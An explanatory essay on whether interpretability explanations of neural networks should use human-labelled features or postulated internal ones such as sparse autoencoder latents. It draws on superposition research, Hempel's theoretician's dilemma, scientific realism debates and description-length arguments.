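# Whether interpretability methods should prefer human-observable features over postulated internal features

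## What is a human-observable feature, and what is a postulated one?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Engineers write the training procedure that adjusts the weights, but nobody chooses their values or can tell by looking at them why a language model gave one answer rather than another. Interpretability researchers try to explain such behaviour, and those who work on mechanistic interpretability look for the explanation in the network's intermediate computations.

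Explanations in this field usually mention features. For instance, one explanation might be that a language model replied in French because it had detected French in the question. Anyone who knows French can check whether a text is in French by reading it. Another explanation might mention one of sixteen thousand internal quantities that a second program inferred from the network's computations. Somebody then studied that quantity and named it "French". Both explanations use the same label, but in the first it came from people who read the text, and in the second somebody chose it afterward as a guess about a quantity that nobody had seen before. Researchers disagree about whether explanations should use only features that people can observe, or may also postulate internal ones.

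### Layers, activations and directions

For any input, each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, called the layer's activation. Anyone who can run the network on their own machine can read these numbers exactly. In a large language model, the list has thousands of entries for each word or word fragment, but two entries are enough to show the idea.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, so an activation is a point on a plane. French text pushes the activation along the direction (1, 0), text about cooking along (−0.5, 0.87), and computer code along (−0.5, −0.87). Each direction has length one, and the three are a third of a turn apart. An English recipe with a cooking strength of 2 gives the activation (−1, 1.73). A French recipe with French and cooking both at strength 2 gives (2, 0) + (−1, 1.73) = (1, 1.73). To read out a property, one multiplies the activation by the property's direction,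 entry by entry, and adds the products, which gives 2 for cooking in the English recipe.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that real networks work roughly like this. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) writes a layer's activation as a sum of terms, where each term is a direction multiplied by a number that measures how strongly some pattern is present in the input. The pattern may be a complicated function of the input, but the step from strengths to activation has to be linear. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give a reason to expect this in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of the activation, so it needs only one step to pick out a property stored along a direction. The best-known illustration is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

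In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that directions are the best representation of every concept, from a weak version, that this is true of some concepts. They find good support for the weak version and a number of counterexamples to the strong one, and they treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation.

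The toy layer has three properties and only two dimensions. Superposition is the hypothesis that real networks also represent more features than they have dimensions, on a large scale, by letting the features' directions overlap. This overlap causes errors. The English recipe reads −1 on the French direction, though it contains no French. A neuron that sets negative values to zero removes this error. The error in the French recipe is harder to correct, because the recipe reads 1 for French and 1 for cooking when both strengths are 2.

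Storing more features than there are dimensions causes little interference if the features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks store more features as the features become sparser. They gave a network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity, meaning each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, so larger spaces can hold far more features.

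If language models also use superposition, that would explain why so many of their neurons are polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things. But Elhage and colleagues chose the features in their toy networks, and they thought it very unclear what carries over to real ones. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. They point to a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues, in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. So the "true features" that superposition is supposed to hide are themselves postulated.

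### Content and vehicle

Authors in this literature use "feature" to mean both something inside a network and a property of its input. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2024) finds both meanings in each of two founding papers. Olah and colleagues (2020) describe features as things inside the network that weights connect, but also write of dog-related features, such as heads, which are in the picture. Elhage and colleagues mostly mean properties of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but also count curve detectors, which are neurons, as features.

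As a remedy, Williams borrows the distinction between a representation's content and its vehicle from the philosophy of cognitive science. The content is what the representation is about, such as an object, property or relation outside the network. The vehicle is what does the representing inside the network, perhaps a neuron or a direction in activation space. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content.

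Usage has not settled since. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) used the content sense, defining features as human-interpretable properties that activations encode. Two months later, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defined them in the vehicle sense, as directions in activation space. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) take the vehicle sense further in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They define a feature as a subspace of a (possibly transformed) activation space and treat whether it means anything as a separate empirical question.

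These two senses raise two questions about a network, which Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. The first is what contents the model has learned to represent, for example whether it tracks properties of its user, and which ones. The second is which parts of the network are the vehicles that carry those contents, for example which part carries the language of the input. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, argues that a network may have several kinds of vehicle in several formats, much as a natural language has both words that refer to objects and sentences that state facts.

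A feature's vehicle is always inside the network, so people reading the input can recognise only its content. A preference for human-observable features is therefore mainly a preference about which contents an explanation may ascribe to a network. It leaves open how researchers should locate the vehicle.

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. The first was a human-understandable concept present in the input. They rejected it because it would exclude properties that a model uses but people don't yet understand. For example, AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has recognised. The second definition allowed any function of the input, but this would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". They tentatively settled on the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably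 devote a neuron. This definition needs no human label, but it refers to a network that in most cases nobody has trained, so features in this sense are far from observable.

### Probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders

Researchers use different tools for labelled and unlabelled features. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, trained on a network's activations to predict a property that people have labelled. If it predicts the property accurately on new inputs, the activations contain information about the property in a form the classifier can use, though the network itself may not use that information.

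An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation while the network runs, such as removing its component along the French direction. Researchers then check whether later computations or the output change. Steering is an intervention that adds or strengthens a direction to change the output in a chosen way.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, much simpler network that learns, without labels, to rebuild the activations of the network under study from a few components at a time. Barez and colleagues describe its standard form.

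1. Researchers run the network on a large body of text and record the activation h at one chosen place.
2. The encoder multiplies h by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets the negative ones to zero. Its output z is longer than h, usually by a whole-number factor, and each entry of z is a latent.
3. The decoder has one direction for every latent. It multiplies each direction by its latent's value and adds the results to give a reconstruction, ĥ. The full collection of directions is the dictionary.
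4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁ as small as possible on average. Here ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared error of the reconstruction, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' values, and λ is a number that sets how heavily the second counts against the first.

The penalty on z makes the result sparse. In the toy layer, the activation of the French recipe, (1, 1.73), equals French at 2 plus cooking at 2. It also equals French at 3, cooking at 3 and code at 1, because the three directions cancel when added in equal amounts. Both sums reproduce the activation exactly, so only the penalty separates them. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.4 for the first and 0.7 for the second, so the objective is lower for the first, which leaves code out.

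The penalty is slightly crude because it leads an SAE to understate the strengths of features. The best score comes from setting French and cooking to 1.9 each, which adds an error of 0.01 but reduces the penalty by 0.02. Barez and colleagues call this tendency shrinkage, and some newer designs avoid it by keeping only the k largest latents and dropping the penalty. Penalizing the number of active latents would be more natural, but that number stays the same under almost every small adjustment, so it gives the training procedure no gradient to follow. Designers also usually fix the length of each dictionary direction, because otherwise an SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser by halving all its latents and doubling the length of all its directions.

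*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) points out that the encoder only approximates the solution of an optimisation problem in a single pass, and that wrong latent values misdescribe the active features even when the reconstruction is accurate. The toy layer has this difficulty. Multiplying by the French direction gives 2 for a French text on a neutral subject and 1 for a French recipe, although French is equally strong in both. No encoder of the form in step 2 can get every such combination right.

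After training, each latent has a number and a direction but no name. A person or a language model then looks through the inputs that activated the latent most and proposes a description of what they share. Later users may reuse that description without repeating the work. For example, *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), a study of models with deliberately implanted quirks, reports taking its latents' labels from Neuronpedia, a public platform for SAEs. It is unclear whether such labels match human concepts in any strict sense, and *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) treats the relation between the two as an open question. It is also unclear whether a second SAE would find the same latents.

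### Three senses of "observable"

Like "feature", "observable" is ambiguous. People may mean that they can label the property in the input, that they can measure the quantity in the network without fitting a model, or only that they can test a claim about it. A feature can be observable in one of these senses but not in another.

In the everyday sense, a feature is human-observable if a person can label it by reading the text, as they easily can with "the text is in French." But that label only describes the text. The claim that the network uses the fact that the text is in French is a separate one about the network's internals, and reading the text, however carefully, can't establish it.

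A neuron's activation fully meets the measurement standard, but the value of measuring it depends on where in the network one does so. Some layers apply a nonlinear step to each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons natural units. The residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output, has no such step. In a thought experiment, Elhage and colleagues transform all the activations in such a space and undo the transformation in the weights that follow. The model is the same, but its individual activations are entirely different, so a measurement of any one of them can be precise without identifying anything meaningful.

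Testing is the most permissive standard. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but one is magnetised, and only someone with a magnet can tell them apart. What counts as observable then depends on what one can do to the system, and an internal feature with no visible mark in the input may still make a difference under the right intervention. Joshi and colleagues also warn against reading too much into a passed test. If a latent's description predicts when the latent will be active on new text, that supports a claim about when it is active, but does not yet show that the latent affects the network's behaviour.

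The usual candidates compare as follows.

| Candidate | Can people label it in the input? | Can researchers read it without fitting a model? | What could count against a claim about it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input attribute, such as "in French" | Yes | Yes, but from the text and not from the network | Readers who reject the label |
| Neuron | Sometimes; many are polysemantic | Yes | Active on inputs that do not fit its description; no effect under intervention |
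| Probe direction | Yes, the labels come first | No | Errors on new labelled inputs; no effect under intervention |
| SAE latent | Only afterwards, and not always | No | A label that fails to predict its activity on new text; no effect under intervention |
| "True" feature under superposition | Not necessarily | No | Very little directly, outside toy networks with known features |

A feature can be more observable in one respect and less in another. A neuron can be measured more directly than a probe direction but is usually harder to label. Probe directions and SAE latents both come from a fitting procedure, and a probe and a latent might even share the same direction. But a probe starts from a concept people have already specified, so its failures are easy to recognise, whereas what a latent represents is also a hypothesis. It therefore seems fair to count probe directions as human-observable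 and latents as postulated, although nobody has observed the probe's direction either.

### Versions of the preference

The strict version of the preference allows only human-labelled properties in an explanation. The tested version also allows a postulated internal feature once it has passed checks that people can run. Under the default version, researchers start with observable features and postulate others only if those fail. All three versions conflict with the view that an explanation must use whatever variables the network uses, whether or not anyone has a word for them.

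Nobody seems to have defended the strict version outright. Concept-based explanation comes closest, especially the concept bottleneck model, a network whose predictions pass through a layer of concepts that people specified in advance. Its designers make the network fit a description in human terms, rather than hoping that such a description fits an ordinary network. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy often suffers when the chosen concepts leave out something relevant. A later variant, the concept embedding model, recovers the accuracy by letting extra, uninterpretable information through the bottleneck. Other work in the same tradition has dropped the requirement that people name the concepts beforehand. So even the researchers most committed to human concepts have tended to loosen the strict rule when it caused problems.

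More researchers support the tested version. Barez and colleagues want a feature's activation to predict the presence of a concept and to be causally relevant to it, so a latent with a plausible label but no demonstrated effect would not qualify. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state, for every claim about a feature, what quantity it concerns and which interventions would bear on it. Neither group requires the feature to start as a human label, and Joshi and colleagues expect that good methods will sometimes find structure that people need new words to describe.

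The default version most resembles "method minimalism", the advice in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind mechanistic interpretability team, 2025) to try simple methods such as prompting and probing first and add complexity only if they fail. The resemblance is loose because the advice ranks methods by their simplicity and the resources they need, not by whether their features are observable. For example, the team counts steering as a simple method, although it works directly on activations.

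Researchers who reverse-engineer networks, trying to recover the algorithm that a network has learned, take the opposing view. Their best argument comes from the AlphaFold case. If a network relies on a property that people have no word for, an explanation in familiar terms will be wrong about that network, however readable it is. Barez and colleagues allow for this in their definition of a concept, which may be any distinct, reusable unit of information and need not have a natural human description. They add that researchers have barely explored such concepts and have mostly studied ones that people readily understand.

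The argument assumes that there is a fact about which variables a network uses, but Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct answer. Biologists describe an organism in terms of organs, cells or molecules, and no level is the one true mechanism. A network that sorts red and blue eggs and cubes might likewise be described either by colour and shape or by four kinds of object. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. This weakens the demand for "the network's own variables", since several sets might qualify. The strict version is still open to objection, because a description made only of human labels could fail all three tests.

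## What did earlier disputes over unobservable entities settle?

The strict version has a precedent in the philosophy of science, where some empiricists wanted theories to mention only what people can observe. They wanted to exclude entities such as electrons, fields and drives, which physicists and psychologists had postulated to explain observable events. In *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, Carl Hempel (1958) set out the best-known version of the case against such entities, although he did not accept its conclusion.

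### The theoretician's dilemma

One of Hempel's examples is the generalisation that wood floats on water and iron sinks, which fails because some woods sink and a hollow iron sphere can float. A better law uses specific gravity, which is a body's weight divided by its volume. A solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. This law accounts for the exceptions and covers every solid and liquid. Hempel treated specific gravity as a hypothetical quantity for the sake of the example, since people compute it from measured weight and volume. But one can restate the law without mentioning specific gravity, by comparing the solid's weight divided by its volume with the liquid's weight divided by its volume.

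If scientists could do this with every theoretical term, the following argument would succeed.

1. The purpose of a theory's terms and principles is to establish definite connections among observable phenomena.
2. If they serve this purpose, a law that links observable conditions directly to observable results could replace them, so they are unnecessary.
3. If they do not serve it, they are unnecessary anyway.
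4. They either serve it or they do not.
5. So the terms and principles of any theory are unnecessary.

The argument depends almost entirely on premise 2, which is easy to defend for specific gravity, because that term has an explicit definition, but harder to defend for most theoretical terms. The psychologist Edward Tolman and his colleagues described what it means for a rat to expect food at a location: if it is hungry, has learned a path, finds the path blocked and has other paths to choose from, it will take the one that points to the food. This fails as a definition in standard logic because an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is not met, so every untested rat would expect food there. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed that the test should fix the term's meaning only for rats that undergo it. The term then has a partial definition, which leaves open whether it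 applies to other rats.

In 1953 the logician William Craig published a theorem that supports premise 2 without any definitions. Ketland sets out the proof in *Craig's Theorem*. If a computer can list a theory's consequences one after another, it can also list only those that contain no theoretical terms, which make up the theory's whole observable content. But this list is not yet a set of axioms, because there must be a procedure for deciding whether any given sentence is an axiom, and a sentence that has not yet appeared on the list might still appear later.

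Craig turned a list of a theory's observable consequences into axioms by repeating each sentence as many times as its place in the list. If "iron rusts in damp air" comes third, the axiom is "iron rusts in damp air, and iron rusts in damp air, and iron rusts in damp air". The repetition doesn't change the meaning, but it lets us check whether a sentence is an axiom by counting the copies, running the list to that place and comparing. The repeated sentences therefore form a proper theory with no theoretical terms and exactly the same observable consequences as the original.

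Hardly anyone wants such a theory, because it has infinitely many axioms, each restating a single consequence of the original theory, and nobody could write them down without that theory to generate them. Ketland quotes the philosopher Hartry Field, who called the procedure "bizarre trickery" and complained that it explains nothing in terms of a few basic principles. An empiricist can still reply with instrumentalism, the view that theoretical terms are a convenience. Mapping Ignorance's *On theory and observation (1)* (2022) describes the position as holding that science may be impossibly complicated without these terms, but that they may add no information about the world beyond the observable facts.

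Hempel's own objection is harder to dismiss as a matter of convenience. Scientists also use theories to make inferences that are only probable, and Craig's theorem covers only what follows with certainty. Suppose that, according to some theory, white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine and ignites at about 30°C, and that "white phosphorus" is the theory's only theoretical term. A chemist whose sample smells of garlic and dissolves in turpentine will infer that it is probably white phosphorus, and so will expect it to ignite at about 30°C. But the theory does not imply that anything with this smell ignites at that temperature, because all its sentences would be true in a world with no white phosphorus. Craig's procedure would therefore leave no axiom connecting smell with ignition, and the chemist would lose a useful prediction.

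Hempel later had doubts about the whole framework, in which a theory is a set of axioms plus sentences that tie some of its terms to observations. Lutz's *On Hempel on Hempel* quotes a 1969 lecture in which Hempel called this picture "misleading in several respects", though "not strictly untenable".

### Observability and realism

The dilemma depends on dividing terms into observational and theoretical ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science*, philosophers have usually meant by "observable" what people can perceive directly, without instruments or inference. Temperature is not observable in this sense, because we see only the position of the liquid in a thermometer. Carnap relied on the distinction but admitted that he could not draw a sharp line. Grover Maxwell made this an objection in 1962, arguing that there is a continuous series from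 looking through a window to looking through spectacles, binoculars, and weak and strong microscopes, with no point at which seeing stops and inferring begins. He concluded that observability is a matter of degree and that where we draw the line has no bearing on what exists.

Human labels for text also differ in how much inference they require. Readers can easily tell that a text is in French. Judging that its author is being sarcastic takes some inference about an absent person, and judging that its argument is misleading takes more, so competent readers will disagree. This is a bigger problem for the strict version, which has to exclude everything on one side of a line, than for the default version, which only ranks candidates by how easily people can recognise them.

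Bas van Fraassen thought a vague line between observable and unobservable things was good enough, since there are clear cases on both sides. In *The Scientific Image* (1980) he defended constructive empiricism, the view that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that what they imply about observable things is true. Accepting a theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate, so scientists can talk about electrons, and mean it literally, while remaining agnostic about whether they exist. Van Fraassen rejected Craig's procedure, and in a passage that Ketland quotes, he called its product "a hobbled and hamstrung version of S's description of everything", where S is the original theory. So even the best-known modern empiricist restricts what scientists should believe without restricting the terms they use. Applied to networks, his view would let researchers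 use SAE latents to predict behaviour without believing that the network computes with them.

Realists answer with the no-miracles argument, usually credited to Hilary Putnam. Scientific theories accurately predict things nobody had yet observed, and realists argue that this success would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. They think it is more reasonable to believe that the theories are approximately true and that the entities they postulate exist. Van Fraassen replied that scientists throw out theories that fail, so the success of the surviving ones is not surprising. Realists respond that selection explains why our theories worked in the past, but not why they keep working in new cases.

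The argument can also fail by ignoring base rates. Suppose one candidate theory in a thousand is true, true theories always pass the tests, and false ones pass one time in a hundred. Among a thousand candidates, one true theory and about ten false ones will pass, so a theory that passes has only about a 9 per cent chance of being true. How strongly passing the tests supports a theory therefore depends on how many false candidates could also pass.

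Ian Hacking tried to avoid arguments about theories altogether. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he described physicists who were looking for free quarks and changed the electric charge on a small niobium ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons. Hacking concluded that electrons are real because experimenters could spray them. His view, known as entity realism, is that if experimenters can reliably use something to affect something else, it exists, even if their theories about it are wrong.

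### Behaviourism and inner causes

Psychologists had a similar dispute over the inner states of animals. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner described a causal chain in which an outside event, such as water deprivation, produces an inner condition, such as thirst, which in turn produces behaviour, such as drinking. In a passage that Hempel quotes, Skinner argued that if each step determines the next by law, the outside event determines the behaviour by law. He concluded that psychologists could leave out the inner condition, since they would have to go back to the outside event anyway to predict or control the behaviour.

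The argument is strongest when there is one cause and one effect. In 1959 Neal Miller considered several of each. Water deprivation, dry food and an injection of salt solution all make a rat thirsty, and thirst affects how much it drinks, how fast it presses a bar for water and how much bitter quinine it will tolerate. Connecting each cause directly to each effect takes nine links, but connecting them through thirst takes only six. The inner variable also makes the theory easier to refute. If one treatment made rats drink more but press the bar less than another did, a single quantity called thirst could not explain both results.

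In 1948, Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl distinguished intervening variables from hypothetical constructs. An intervening variable only summarises relations among observed quantities, so someone who accepts those relations has nothing further to doubt. A hypothetical construct is a supposed entity or process that has properties beyond the observations that led to it. Thirst is an intervening variable if it is just a number computed from how a rat has been treated, and a hypothetical construct if it is a bodily state that a physiologist might one day locate.

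The same latent can be an intervening variable or a hypothetical construct. It is an intervening variable when researchers use it only as a number that the SAE computes from an activation, for example as an input to a classifier. If they add that the network itself uses this latent to detect French, they are proposing a hypothetical construct and need further evidence. The checks in the tested version matter mainly for this second kind of claim, because showing that the SAE computes a number doesn't require an intervention.

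Behaviourism lost ground largely because it failed to explain behaviour. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) lists language acquisition, concept learning, problem-solving and working memory among the things it could not account for. In the 1960s psychologists turned to mental representations and information processing. Noam Chomsky's 1959 review of Skinner's book on language pointed to a further weakness. The stimulus was supposed to be the observable part of the theory, but Skinner sometimes inferred it from the response. For example, he explained a remark about a painting by the property that prompted it. Someone looking at the painting might say that it is Dutch, or that it hangs too low, and the psychologist would have to work out from the remark which property was responsible.

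The same thing can happen to an explanation in human-observable features. Any text has a vast number of properties that people could label. If a researcher picks a property to account for the model's answer after seeing that answer, its role in the explanation is a guess, even though the property itself is observable.

Davies and Khakzar see a similar cognitive revolution under way in the study of neural networks. They call a method behaviourist if it explains an output by the parts of the input that mattered most, or by the smallest change to the input that would have altered the output. They compare mechanistic interpretability to cognitive psychology because both study representations and the operations on them. They consider the two approaches complementary, and say that researchers still need to explain particular outputs, for instance in medicine.

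The comparison with the cognitive revolution gives a good reason to look inside a network, but it is less useful for choosing between kinds of feature. Davies and Khakzar place both probes and dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, on the cognitive side. A researcher who probes for French is already making claims about internal states, so she is not a behaviourist even if she uses only human labels.

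### Are features real?

For a neural network, something like premise 2 of Hempel's argument holds without Craig's theorem, because the weights already define an exact function from inputs to outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that any output has at least one complete explanation, which is a record of the network's whole computation on that input. This record amounts to a proof that the input gives the output. They don't count it as a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating, and Craig's axioms had the same fault. So the fact that we could in principle do without a postulated feature is no objection to it. The feature has to be justified in other ways, such as by showing that it reduces description length (the bits needed to state an explanation and whatever it leaves unexplained)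 or predicts something new.

Some sciences now have a predictor of this sort in place of a theory. King (2026) notes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that deep networks such as AlphaFold often predict accurately without the explicit symbolic theories that scientists have traditionally favoured. But King does not think such a system does all of a scientist's job, since a purely predictive model need not formulate explanatory hypotheses or revise its own concepts.

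Ayonrinde and Jaburi are realists about features, and they apply the no-miracles argument twice. First, they treat the trained network like a scientific theory. The network makes accurate predictions on new data, which they argue would be a miracle if its internal representations did not correspond at least roughly to things in the world. They infer that the network contains an explanation of its own behaviour that researchers can find. Then they apply the argument to a researcher's proposed explanation. If it correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions show that those activations are representations, they argue that it would be a strange coincidence for the explanation to be wrong about how the network works.

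The first application seems to me the weaker one, or at least to prove less than it needs to.

 

Williams and colleagues ask whether language models that predict text well represent causal facts about real entities or only syntactic and distributional properties of words. Their success at predicting text would be no miracle in either case. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, hold that establishing what a model's mechanisms reveal about the world ultimately requires evidence from outside interpretability.

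The argument about the researcher's explanation is better, because it rests on predictions that could fail at any layer. Few explanations have met that standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite an account of how a small network does modular arithmetic as one that might, but they concede that other explanations fit less well layer by layer and that the usual statistical tests may be much too weak. With thousands of latents and many possible labels for each, some wrong labels will pass an easy test by luck. The argument applies equally to human-observable and postulated features, since it requires only that the explanation predict the activations and survive interventions.

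It is unclear how many researchers share this realism. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, classified five papers and found three that treat a network's representations as constructions and none that treat them as real structures to be discovered. But one person classified all the papers, which were general work on topics such as interpretability and explainable reinforcement learning, so the result is little evidence of what people who study SAEs think.

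### What remains unobserved in a network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to postulate before they could detect them. They say the comparison is imperfect because interpretability researchers can measure every activation exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any number in the network. A physicist with the same access could see and move every particle in the universe. Unlike atoms in the nineteenth century, whose existence one could reasonably doubt, a layer's activations are known to exist.

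Hacking's test is too easy to pass in a neural network. Physicists could only spray the niobium ball with particles that exist, whereas a researcher can add any direction to an activation, even a random one, and a large enough addition will usually change the output. That change only confirms that the network's later layers respond to the activation. To support the label "French", an intervention has to produce the particular effects expected from French and not from an arbitrary direction.

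Nobody can tell from measurements alone what an internal state represents. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the example of certain cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. The cells' activity correlates with edges in the image, with boundaries between objects and with elements of a texture, so correlation alone cannot show which of these they represent. Baker and colleagues distinguish four questions about an internal state: whether it carries information about something, whether that information is relevant to the system's goals, whether it is in a format that later stages could use, and whether they do use it. Researchers in different fields require different combinations of these before they call something a representation. Two researchers who agree on every measurement can therefore disagree about whether a network represents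 French, because only one of them requires that later stages use the information.

The numbers in an activation also don't determine how to divide it into parts. Joshi and colleagues trace the field's conflicting uses of "feature" to a real disagreement about the right level of analysis. In the toy layer with two neurons, the French recipe had the activation (1, 1.73), which is French at strength 2 plus cooking at strength 2. Up to rounding, it is also a single direction, (0.5, 0.87), at strength 2, which someone might call "French cooking". Both descriptions fit the activation equally well, and measuring it more precisely would not help us choose between them. We would have to look at other inputs, such as French texts about politics and English recipes, and at whether later layers respond to French and cooking separately.

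## Which choice does simplicity favour?

In the toy layer, "French plus cooking" and "French cooking" described the French recipe's activation equally well. Scientists often settle such ties by choosing the simpler explanation, a rule called Ockham's razor. The rule seems to support human-observable features, because an explanation that mentions only these posits nothing new. But people who postulate internal features also appeal to simplicity. Miller's account of his rats needed fewer links once he postulated thirst, and a feature inside a network might likewise replace a long list of separate observations.

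### Four kinds of simplicity

Both sides can appeal to simplicity because the word has several meanings. An explanation of a network may be simple because it mentions few kinds of entity, or because only a few of its features are active for any one input, which the sparsity penalty in an SAE encourages. It may also be simple because its full description is short, counting the corrections for its errors. Or the tool that produced it may be simple, as a probe is compared with an SAE.

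*Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025), a review of how scientists use simplicity, draws a similar distinction. A model has parsimony by components if it has few meaningful parts, such as causes or variables. It has parsimony by constraints if it could fit only a few of the patterns the data might have shown, and the review lists short description length as one way to enforce this. Quantum electrodynamics has many theoretical components but makes extremely precise predictions, so it has parsimony by constraints but not by components.

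The strict version of the preference does best when we count kinds of entity, but even then it is only slightly simpler than the alternative, because a researcher who trains a probe for French still adds an internal quantity to the explanation. Her advantage over a researcher who uses an SAE is that she adds one quantity per label instead of thousands at once.

### Counting the bits

Description length makes the comparison exact. Suppose that a sender wants to tell a receiver a network's activations on some set of inputs, using as few bits as possible. With a feature-based explanation, the sender transmits three things:

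description length = dictionary + codes + residual

The dictionary contains the features, for example as directions. The codes record which features are active on each input, and how strongly. Together they approximate the activations, and the residual is the correction needed to recover the real ones. Under the minimum description length principle, the best explanation is the one with the smallest total description length. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to interpretability in two parts, an explanation's complexity and the information it loses. They treat the lost information as a measure of faithfulness.

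The network that sorts red and blue eggs and cubes gives a small example. Suppose we want to describe its activations on twenty images, five of each type, and that each feature vector takes 32 bits. (The bit counts are the author's own arithmetic, and a real vector would take far more.) One account has a direction for colour and another for shape, and uses two bits per image, one for red or blue and one for egg or cube. A second account has a separate vector for each of the four object types, and also uses two bits per image, to identify the type. A third memorises the twenty activations, and uses log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits per image to identify the activation.

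| Account | Vectors | Active per image | Dictionary | Codes | Total before residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour and shape | 2 | 2 | 64 bits | 40 bits | 104 bits |
| Four object types | 4 | 1 | 128 bits | 40 bits | 168 bits |
| Twenty memorised images | 20 | 1 | 640 bits | 86 bits | 726 bits |

Colour and shape give the shortest account before we count the residual. Memorising the images leaves no residual, because each vector is the activation itself. The other accounts leave out everything else the network registered, such as an object's size or the lighting. Memorising therefore beats colour and shape only if the colour-and-shape residual is more than 622 bits, or about 31 bits per image. The four object types beat colour and shape if they reduce the residual by more than 64 bits, or 3.2 per image. They might do so if the network treats red cubes in a way that "red"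 and "cube" together don't predict.

The result also depends on the amount of data. With 2,000 images, the four object types need to save only 0.03 bits per image, because the extra vectors still take up 64 bits in total. Memorising becomes harder to justify because every new image adds a vector, so it would now have to save about 41 bits per image.

The accounts rank differently if we measure the simplicity of the tool rather than the length of the account. Memorising gives the longest account but needs the simplest tool, since it only involves recording the activations.

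### Why a sparsity penalty can favour longer accounts

An SAE's training objective includes the reconstruction error and the strengths of the active latents, but no charge for the dictionary. In the example, suppose that colour and shape lie at right angles and that a red cube has strength 1 on each. Describing it with two latents gives a total strength of 2. A single "red cube" latent, pointing halfway between the two, reproduces the same activation at a strength of 1.41. With λ = 0.1, the penalty falls from 0.20 to 0.14, so training rewards the account with four object types although it is 64 bits longer. (An SAE's latents can't be negative, so it would need separate latents for red, blue, egg and cube, but two of them would still be active for each image.)

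Memorising the images does better still, because each image also needs only one active latent and is reconstructed without error. Only the size of the dictionary, which the designers choose in advance, prevents an SAE from memorising.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed using description length instead of sparsity to choose between SAEs. They analysed a case like the French recipe, where an SAE can use two features, A and B, or add a third for "A and B together". Adding the third always reduces the average number of active features, because one feature replaces two whenever A and B coincide, but it doesn't always shorten the description.

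Suppose one text in ten is in French and one in ten is about cooking. If the two are independent, one text in a hundred is both. The entropy formula that Ayonrinde and colleagues use then gives a code length of about 0.938 bits per text with one feature for French and one for cooking, and 0.954 bits with a third feature for French cooking, so the third feature isn't worth adding. But if nine texts in a hundred are both, adding the third feature shortens the code from 0.938 to 0.598 bits. The simpler choice therefore depends on how often French and cooking occur together.

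Ayonrinde and colleagues also estimated description lengths for GPT-2, an early language model. If L₀ latents are active out of a dictionary of D, and each strength takes B bits, the codes take at most about L₀(B + log₂ D) bits, because each active latent requires B bits for its strength and log₂ D bits to identify it. An existing SAE with 65 active latents out of 25,000, and 7 bits per strength, takes 1,405 bits per token (a word or word fragment). Sending the activation's 768 entries directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. They give 13,993 bits for the opposite extreme, one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. This figure seems to be a mistake, because it multiplies the bits that identify the latent by 7 instead of adding 7. Their formula gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the SAE takes.

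These totals leave out the dictionary, which Ayonrinde and colleagues justify by noting that the sender transmits it only once. At 7 bits per entry, the dictionary would take about 134 million bits to send. The SAE would save that many bits after roughly 34,000 tokens, which is a small amount of text for a language model.

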